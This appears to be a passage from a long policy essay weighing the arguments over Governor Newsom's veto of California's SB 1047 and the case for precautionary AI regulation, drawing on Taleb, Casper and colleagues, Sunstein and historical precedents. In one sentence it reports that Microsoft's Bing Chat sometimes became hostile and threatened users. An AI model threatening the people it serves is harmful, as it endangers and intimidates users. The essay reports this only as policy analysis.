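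Newsom also pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that was preparing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Representative Zoe Lofgren had used the same eight words in a letter to Senator Wiener seven weeks earlier. The shared wording suggests that Newsom's office had read her letter, but not that the letter determined his decision.

His objections to the bill's design would stand however dangerous AI turned out to be. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks.

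Newsom then conceded that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made developers write safety protocols and follow them.

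The concession and the veto are compatible if Newsom would accept evidence short of a catastrophe, such as laboratory tests or a measured trend in capabilities. On that reading, he wanted a well-founded forecast and thought the bill wasn't based on one.

### The argument in four steps

Combined with what other opponents said, Newsom's reasons form a general argument:

1. Nobody has shown that frontier models add much to the danger of a catastrophe.
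2. The costs of a law are more certain than its benefits.
3. A mistaken law may regulate the wrong models, and legislators would find it hard to repeal.
4. The evidence will improve, so the legislature should wait.

The steps in the argument depend on one another. An unproven danger is no reason to veto a law that has no drawbacks. A law with drawbacks might still be worth trying if legislators could easily repeal it later, and poor evidence is a reason to wait only if better evidence is coming.

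### An unproven harm

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks were "still in their infancy".

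Lofgren cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on openly released models. The paper had found too little research to establish how much risk such models add, but it had not found that the added risk is small.

Eight business and policy groups went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That test would rule out any law meant to prevent the first such attack. They also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they can't acquire new skills independently. But a person could misuse a model without that ability, and most of the harms in SB 1047 involved misuse.

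Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, made a more demanding version of the argument. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should keep to existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risk. He pointed to earlier false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security. Many also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case in which they had.

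These examples are a good reason to discount confident predictions of disaster. They are weaker evidence about future models, because each concerns a system less capable than the ones SB 1047 anticipated. Casado also cited self-driving cars and medical diagnosis to show that AI is safe, but a legislator can't learn from a car's safety record whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

Casado defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. He cited Bommasani, Arora and colleagues in support, but their paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) uses the term in its usual sense of any added risk. If a model doubled an amateur's chance of making a known pathogen, that would be a marginal risk by the paper's definition but arguably not by Casado's, since biological weapons already exist.

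Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, saying that the bill addressed tangible threats to public safety, not "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

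This was evidence that informed people were concerned. But Wiener was relying mostly on expert judgement about where the technology was going, and an opponent could fairly ask for stronger evidence, such as an experiment comparing novices who use a model with novices who use only a search engine. Researchers can run that experiment without waiting for an attack. Even after the veto, a California Assembly hearing paper described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic.

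But a lack of proof doesn't make a danger improbable. The first step depends on a further claim, either that the chance of harm is too low to matter or that people who want to restrict others must prove their case first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the second claim, which tests of AI models can't confirm or refute.

### How certain are the costs?

The NetChoice letter contrasted theoretical harms with damage to California's economy that was "all too real". That damage was also a forecast in August 2024, because the bill hadn't taken effect. Opponents predicted that companies would leave the state, withhold products or stop publishing open models.

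Wiener replied that people had predicted an exodus before California passed its data privacy law, and that it never came. The bill also applied to any developer of a covered model that did business in California, so moving away wouldn't by itself have exempted a company. But companies can also withhold a product. Lofgren noted that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. Those rules were different from SB 1047, but they gave opponents an example of what they feared.

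Open models were the hardest case. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had done proper safety tests could be liable after somebody else modified the model. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, disputed this in *Setting the Record Straight*, his reply to the House Democrats. He pointed out that anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training would take over responsibility for safety. But removing a published model's safeguards usually costs far less than that, so Surman's worry still applies to the modifications a developer has most reason to fear.

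In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) doubted that the bill would reduce the danger, even if the danger was real. They argued that someone in another state could publish a modified model, which would reach California over the internet. They expected the bill to do little to stop people from building weapons and preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

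This is the best argument for the veto, because a person can accept it and still believe the danger is serious. Take the earlier example of a $1 billion law that prevents one in ten catastrophes costing $500 billion each. It pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. If the law prevents only one in a hundred, the expected benefit is:

*p* × 0.01 × $500 billion = *p* × $5 billion

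The second law is worth passing only if the chance of catastrophe, *p*, exceeds 20 per cent. A legislator who puts it at 10 per cent should vote for the first law and against the second.

Lofgren and Eshoo didn't show that SB 1047 was closer to the second law. Controls on laboratory equipment do nothing about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered, and the most capable models come from a few large companies that can't easily ignore California. But the bill's supporters hadn't measured its effect either. They could point out that developers had already promised to do most of what it required, which suggests that companies could afford to comply. But it also suggests that the bill would have less benefit, since it would add less to what companies were already doing.

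### Size as a stand-in for danger

Many researchers share Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it only roughly indicates a model's capabilities, which in turn only roughly indicate the harm it might do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's warning that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence behind the figures in American and European rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure.

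Better methods could make a threshold go out of date. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing in 2024, and both figures halve every year. By 2027 a developer could build an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations for $12.5 million. SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the compute threshold to cover that model, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded it. Newsom's complaint about adaptability therefore applies more to the bill's cost floor than to its compute threshold.

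Defenders of thresholds mostly concede that thresholds are crude, but argue that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to look at before anyone can test them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason that laws use thresholds. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that thresholds based on compute and cost may be the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. They argue that when the duty is to register a model or file documents, a badly placed threshold only makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

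A poorly chosen threshold does more harm when it triggers heavier duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts compute as a first filter but warns against using it to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable. SB 1047 was largely consistent with that advice. Developers had to test a model based on its compute and cost, while the ban on release depended on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

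Newsom's alternative was to look at how and where people use a system. That works well for an AI that screens job applicants, because the danger comes from how the employer uses it, but it works badly for a model that could help make a weapon. An attacker would decide how to use that model and wouldn't register the use as high-risk. The developer would already have released the model by the time anyone could classify the deployment.

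In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A badly aimed rule can do both. For example, a fire code that covered only large buildings would burden empty warehouses and miss small workshops full of solvents. But one would fix that gap by extending the code to the workshops. Similarly, extending SB 1047 to small, dangerous models would have affected many more developers, including the start-ups its opponents wanted to protect.

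A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so he evidently didn't consider a compute threshold reason enough to veto a bill. His defenders can argue that SB 53 attaches lighter duties to the threshold, mainly disclosure, so setting it in the wrong place does less harm. That is reasonable, but it means the objection to SB 1047 was really to the duties it imposed.

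### Could legislators correct a mistake?

Newsom wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but the groups behind the NetChoice letter objected even to the bill's provision for updating the definition of a covered model. The definition depended on the average market price of cloud computing, which the groups thought nobody could work out because big customers negotiate private discounts. They feared that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim".

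Critics thus attacked the bill both for being too rigid and for being too easy to change. Both problems are real, because a fixed threshold goes out of date and an adjustable one leaves developers unsure whether the law will cover their next model. Any rule for a fast-moving technology will have at least one of these problems, so neither is a reason to reject SB 1047 in particular unless the bill handled the trade-off unusually badly.

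The legislature could also have amended the law later. In California, this usually takes a simple majority of both houses and the governor's agreement. Legislators can also include a sunset clause, which sets a date when a law expires unless they renew it. A sunset clause would have addressed much of the worry about a permanent mistake. But companies may invest less in complying with a law that might soon expire, and every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to defeat it.

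Colorado tried signing a bill first and amending it later. Governor Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. A legislature can evidently step back from an AI law, at least before companies have to comply.

After that it may be harder. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few large firms had to comply with SB 1047, those firms could influence the regulators to protect their own position. They might come to like rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. So amendment and sunset clauses weaken the third step of the argument but don't refute it.

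### What the state was waiting for

Lofgren asked the legislature to put SB 1047 aside for further study. She said the bill held companies to federal guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, had published a detailed draft in July. Gandhi said the bill wouldn't have required anyone to follow it, and the final text indeed told developers only to consider such guidance. Lofgren overstated what the bill required, but she was right that the standards were unsettled.

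Elizabeth Kelly, the head of the US AI Safety Institute, said much the same ten weeks after the veto. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024) quotes her as saying it is hard to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". If the institute couldn't say which safeguards worked, a California court would have had trouble deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

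Wiener answered that a legislature that insists on completely clear standards will never pass anything. He had based the bill on industry practice and federal guidance so that its requirements could change as both improved. Opponents considered this approach vague rather than flexible, and without court decisions to go on, neither side could prove its point.

Waiting makes sense only if somebody is collecting the evidence and legislators know what finding would change their vote. Casado wanted "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk but named no such finding, so an investor in AI companies could always say that this understanding had not yet been reached. Fortune (2024) quotes him admitting that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias, and he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

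Bommasani and colleagues published a better answer on 24 September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and they wanted a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice make a pathogen might still agree on what the state should do if a test shows that a model can.

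Casper and colleagues object that the proposal's milestones are "unworkably vague", since nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. They also point out that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Li, a co-founder of World Labs. She had called SB 1047 "overly and arbitrarily restrictive", according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of a business lobby that opposed the bill. Five days after she signed the proposal, Newsom asked her and other experts to supply the missing evidence. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it, and Narayanan, who was not among the five, had reached similar conclusions on his own.

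In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others made the position more specific and disclosed several of their outside interests. They recommended that governments immediately require major AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, and legally protect outsiders who test AI models in good faith, to get the evidence for other laws. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation.

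Vetoing SB 1047 blocked tests and audits that would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. The federal work he pointed to was outside California's control. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission.

Newsom's defenders can reply that the state could have required public reporting without the bill's other provisions. Even Lofgren and Eshoo supported the reporting requirements, along with the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But a California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills, so Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole. He might have secured a narrower bill by asking for one while legislators could still amend SB 1047.

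### This bill or any bill

The people who welcomed the veto did not all want the same thing.

| | What they opposed | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | SB 1047's design and the evidence behind it | Preventive rules based on evidence, from California alone if necessary |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | The bill's core duties, and a state acting on a national question | Public reporting, whistleblower protection, federal controls on weapon-making tools |
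| Casado | Any new regime for AI before its marginal risk is understood | Existing rules for computer systems, and research |

Bommasani and colleagues did not take a position on the veto. They objected to highly committal policy without strong evidence but never defined "highly committal". SB 1047 is hard to classify by that standard because it combined paperwork with a ban that could have stopped the release of a product worth billions.

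Only Casado's position would rule out nearly every frontier AI law, and Newsom's message doesn't support it. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Casado's firm, thanked the governor for choosing growth over "doomerism", but Newsom had expressly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also promised to work with the legislature on AI in its next session. If a better bill was likely within a year, the veto deprived California of about a year of whatever protection SB 1047 would have given. If no other bill was likely, the governor should have compared SB 1047 with having no law at all, and its faults would have had to be much worse to justify a veto.

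Lofgren had a similar choice in Congress. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that AI risk was a matter for the federal government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then wrote to the members of Congress who had sought the veto. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group asked them to pass the parts of the bill they had said they supported, starting with whistleblower protections.

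## What is the case for acting before the risk is proven?

If a governor vetoes a frontier AI bill, companies will go on building more capable models without it, and the outcome of that is uncertain too. People who want a law before the risk is proven usually accept that the law could turn out to be a mistake. But they think a needless law would do less damage than a missing one, and that some of the damage from a missing law would be permanent. They defend this view with several arguments that are easy to confuse but support different laws.

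### Harm that nobody can undo

The most uncompromising argument comes from the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, who distinguish harm from ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing. Taleb and his colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for losses that a society can recover from, but reject it for extinction or the collapse of a whole ecosystem, because the loss is permanent and they treat its cost as infinite.

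They also argue that small chances of ruin add up. If each gamble carries the same independent chance of ruin, *p*, then after *n* gambles:

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each gamble carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 gambles and 63 per cent after 10,000. Each gamble looks reasonable on its own, but a society that keeps accepting them will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

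Taleb and his co-authors also think that doubts about scientific forecasts should make people more cautious about a technology. Suppose a society is 4 units away from ruin, and the effects of a new technology follow a bell curve centred on no change. The chance of ruin is about 1 in 32,000 if the standard deviation is 1 unit, and about 1 in 44 if it is 2 units. A governor who vetoes a bill because its effects are hard to predict applies similar reasoning to the law, but the same reasoning applied to the technology favours restriction.

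Treating ruin as infinitely bad is the weakest part of the argument. If any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, then a law with even a small chance of pushing AI development into a less careful country is also unacceptable. The argument that repeated gambles eventually end in ruin doesn't require ruin to be infinitely bad, but it assumes that the danger stays the same each time. If the first model carried a 1 per cent chance of ruin and each later model carried half the chance of the one before it, the total chance would never exceed 2 per cent.

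Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because an accident stays local, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed. By that test, the principle would cover a permanent loss of human control over AI but not a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, although SB 1047 covered that too.

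Their example of genetically modified crops now looks weaker. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than others. Taleb could reply that a few decades without visible harm can't rule out a rare disaster. That is true, but it leaves unclear what evidence could exempt a new technology from the principle within anyone's lifetime.

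The principle also gives only limited support to a bill like SB 1047. Taleb and his co-authors prefer removing a threat to adding safeguards around it, because they expect added safeguards to create new dangers. A legislator who agreed would rather stop a company from training a dangerous model than require an audit of it.

### Harm that outruns the law

Even a harm that isn't permanent can grow faster than a legislature can respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to power grids and financial markets, where a small fault can cascade because the parts depend on one another. Many companies build their products on the same few models, so a defect in one model can appear in many industries at once.

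They conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken as information improves, as it can in a pandemic. Closing the borders early may keep a disease out even if the government knows little about it, but the closure achieves less if the government waits to learn more. If an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every three days, a government that spends 30 days collecting data will face about 100,000 cases by the end.

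The analogy with epidemics is good on timing but weaker on evidence. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a new infection is growing because they have watched many others spread, but nobody can do the same for harm from AI. A government can also reopen a border in a day, while repealing a statute takes much longer. Kolt and colleagues recognise this problem and want early rules to include ways of revising them.

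The need for speed is mainly a reason to give somebody the power to act before a problem appears. In one of their examples, a regulator steps in when a widely used stock-trading tool turns out to have a flaw, before losses mount. The regulator can do that only if the legislature has already created the office and given it authority. More than seven months passed between SB 1047's introduction and its veto, so a legislature that started drafting after the flaw appeared would be far too late.

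### When the proof is the disaster

In 1924, some workers who made leaded petrol died of lead poisoning. The next year Yandell Henderson, who chaired a medical research board for the US aviation service, predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. His warning, recounted in slides from CCCEP (2015), a British research centre on climate policy, proved correct. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

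Lead poisoned people slowly, so governments had time to study it and change course. A sudden catastrophe might not allow that. Taleb and his co-authors say that evidence of ruin comes too late by definition, because the evidence is the ruin itself. They compare anyone reassured because no disaster has happened yet to a Russian roulette player who has survived so far.

The space shuttle *Challenger* is a less extreme example, which Casper and colleagues use in their criticism of evidence-based AI policy. *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even with a 28 per cent chance of disaster per flight, nine safe flights in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The opponents of SB 1047 who called its harms "entirely theoretical" were relying on a similar record, and that record was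 for older models.

But *Challenger* also had warning signs. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and some of them argued against the launch the night before it took place. An unprecedented disaster may still have warning signs that people can look for, so this argument is a stronger case for compulsory testing and incident reports than for a ban.

### What the evidence leaves out

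AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell base their case more on the quality of the evidence than on the size of the danger. They want policymakers to use evidence, but they object to requiring strong evidence before passing any rule. They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of what legislators need to know.

Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers and regulators could not learn from them. Until about 2020, most leading developers shared their code and methods much more freely.

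Another bias comes from what researchers can measure. They can easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtler associations that affect how it describes people are harder to detect. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly tracked models' general capabilities. Unprecedented harms have no past cases to count, so a policymaker who relies only on observed harm will miss them.

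Industry also pays for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also cite work by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they studied had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. Researchers' own interests may matter too. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more concern with performance than with ethics or users' rights.

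Legislators can tell from these facts that evidence is missing, but not what it would show. An unpublished test may have been reassuring, but a company has an obvious reason to publish a reassuring test, so its silence should make legislators slightly more suspicious. Not all the bias favours industry. People who worry about AI also fund and carry out research, and several developers reported in 2025 that they couldn't rule out their own models helping novices to make biological weapons.

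### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Companies have used demands for proof to delay regulation before. According to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, industries in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then told governments to wait until the doubt was gone.

One paper invites readers to guess the origin of three quotations. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, Zoe Lofgren and other House Democrats told Governor Newsom, in a letter about SB 1047, that current evidence doesn't justify precaution.

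S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the tobacco campaign, later condemned it, writing that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence about AI, since someone with good reason to ask for more research would use much the same words. The tobacco industry was asking for proof that largely existed, because by 1965 large studies had followed smokers for years and counted their deaths. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Still, the history of tobacco is a reason to ask who benefits from a call for more research and what result would satisfy them.

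The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting on a prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In a passage that Casper and his co-authors quote, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway point out that the prediction led researchers to look for the damage. Legislators had two advantages then that they lack with AI. Chemists could test the key reactions in a laboratory, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the gas in spray cans.

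### Rules about how and rules about what

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may build and release. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation and banning an ingredient is substantive. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

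They list 15 measures that a government could adopt without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Most are duties to document or report something:

| Measure | What the government could learn |
|---|---|
| Registering frontier models | Who is building them, including models for internal use only |
| Internal and independent risk assessments | What the tests found, including results a company would rather not publish |
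| Reports on security and shutdown procedures | Whether a developer could contain a model that went wrong |
| Monitoring and incident reports after release | How people use the model, and how often it causes trouble |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What the official reports omit |

In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

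Requiring developers to document hazards matters partly because the law can otherwise discourage them from doing so. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording a hazard, since an injured customer's lawyer may later show the record to a jury. Ford lost a case over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision, after its internal papers came out in court. A company that looks for dangers and records them may therefore face more legal trouble than one that never looks. If every developer has to keep records, none can gain a legal advantage by not keeping them.

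Casper and his co-authors answer two objections. The first is that the duties are burdensome, and they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The second is that reporting rules will lead to bans. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses.

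Both replies are reasonable, but their distinction between process and substance is too sharp. A duty to get an independent assessment before release can delay a product for months if few people are qualified to do one. Fei-Fei Li feared that SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which concerned how developers work, would change what they were willing to publish. Reports can also falsely reassure people if the tests behind them are poor.

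Process regulation also fits poorly with the argument about ruin. Someone who expects AI to cause an irreversible catastrophe has little reason to be satisfied with paperwork. But believing that the evidence is biased is not, by itself, a reason to support a ban. SB 1047 had provisions to suit both positions. Casper and his co-authors' reasoning supports the bill's protocols, audits and incident reports, but leaves open whether the state knew enough to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

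### Disputed threats in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle covers extinction by AI, even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival at all. They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers that scientists accept as possible but can't quantify, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute, and they place extinction by AI in the last group.

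International rulings have applied ideas similar to the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that governments must take precautions where the science is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source.

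Druzin and his co-authors conclude from these and other authorities that governments have a duty to regulate the possible threat of extinction by AI. They also derive this duty from the right to life. Some of the authorities they cite weigh against this conclusion. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay. The Rio wording itself refers to environmental damage.

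The principle is easier to defend on the more modest reading, which allows a government to act on a disputed threat but doesn't require it to. Read this way, the principle also helps a government answer a claim that its rules are an unfair barrier to trade. A California legislator who is more convinced by Hinton than by LeCun can find support in the asbestos ruling, which lets governments act before the experts agree but doesn't settle which of them is right.

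Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who spoke for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His country could lose its land to the rising sea while larger countries waited for certainty. Countries that might lose more from AI than they expect to gain could make a similar plea.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against every unproven risk forbids regulating, doing nothing, and every step in between. Sunstein was criticizing wording like that of the 1998 Wingspread statement, in which a group of scientists and activists said that people proposing a risky activity should bear the burden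 of proof. His *Laws of Fear* (2005) made the same case at book length.

Applied to AI, a strict rule might delay a model that could help find a new medicine, and patients might die in the meantime. Permitting the model might help somebody make a weapon. A principle that rejects any option with a possible serious harm would therefore reject both delaying the model and permitting it.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and forget the side effects of regulation. Many also assume that nature is safer than technology. These habits can also make people too cautious about a law. A governor may veto a bill because a company leaving the state is easier to picture than a disaster that has never happened.

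Taleb and his co-authors answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. Their principle doesn't forbid crossing a road, because someone who crosses risks one life and other people can learn from an accident. Limiting precaution to ruin removes most of the paralysis, but the paralysis returns if ruin is possible on both sides, for example if a law delays an AI that would have helped stop an engineered pandemic. Legislators would then have to compare the two probabilities, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

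Druzin and his co-authors point out that Sunstein himself makes an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle," for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, he thinks a large margin of safety makes sense and regulators should look for the cheapest way to get it. Opponents of AI laws who cite him therefore need to explain why AI falls outside the exception. Supporters can't use it to justify every bill, since he still asks for the least costly measure that works.

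The regulation of bacon shows a practical way to avoid paralysis. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Banning nitrites would have removed that danger but brought back the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of government monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the compounds. Regulators could reduce one danger without bringing back the other because chemists understood how each arose.

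### How often were the warnings wrong?

The case for acting early depends partly on how often early warnings prove true. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies on dangers such as asbestos and overfishing. In each case, governments were slow to heed a warning. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

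Maynard found that very odd in his review of the book, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. "How could you tell?" he asked. A mistaken precaution often prevents people from gathering the evidence that would show it was mistaken. For example, if a regulator rejects a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody takes it, so nobody finds out whether it was safe.

The agency tried again in its second volume, in 2013. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science had established with high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk wasn't real. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They checked each one against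 reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise against national reviews or journal articles.

Only four of the 88 met the definition:

- the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs
- extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did less damage than expected

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution had created a risk of its own.

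Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too limited to show that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", as they conclude. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, so the result measures how often those critics were right by a strict definition, not the share of all precautionary rules that proved needless. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to roughly 33. The definition also leaves out rules that prevent a small but real harm at far too high a cost, and many critics of AI laws expect rules of this kind.

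False alarms can do damage even without regulation. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government acted on it, but British parents did, and vaccination rates fell. The first volume has the opposite problem, because its editors looked for warnings that had come true. The two volumes show that governments have often reacted too late and that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but legislators can't use either volume to work out how likely a new warning is to be right.

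### A precaution that did harm

The 1976 swine flu vaccination program is the clearest case of a precaution that hurt people. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain then on record had caused an epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked leading scientists what to do, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Congress approved $135 million with little debate.

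The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when the programme stopped in December. Officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what officials knew. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, so a $135 million programme would have been worth the money if it had a 2 per cent chance of preventing a similar loss. But officials also had evidence that the danger was smaller than they feared. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested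 that the disease was mild.

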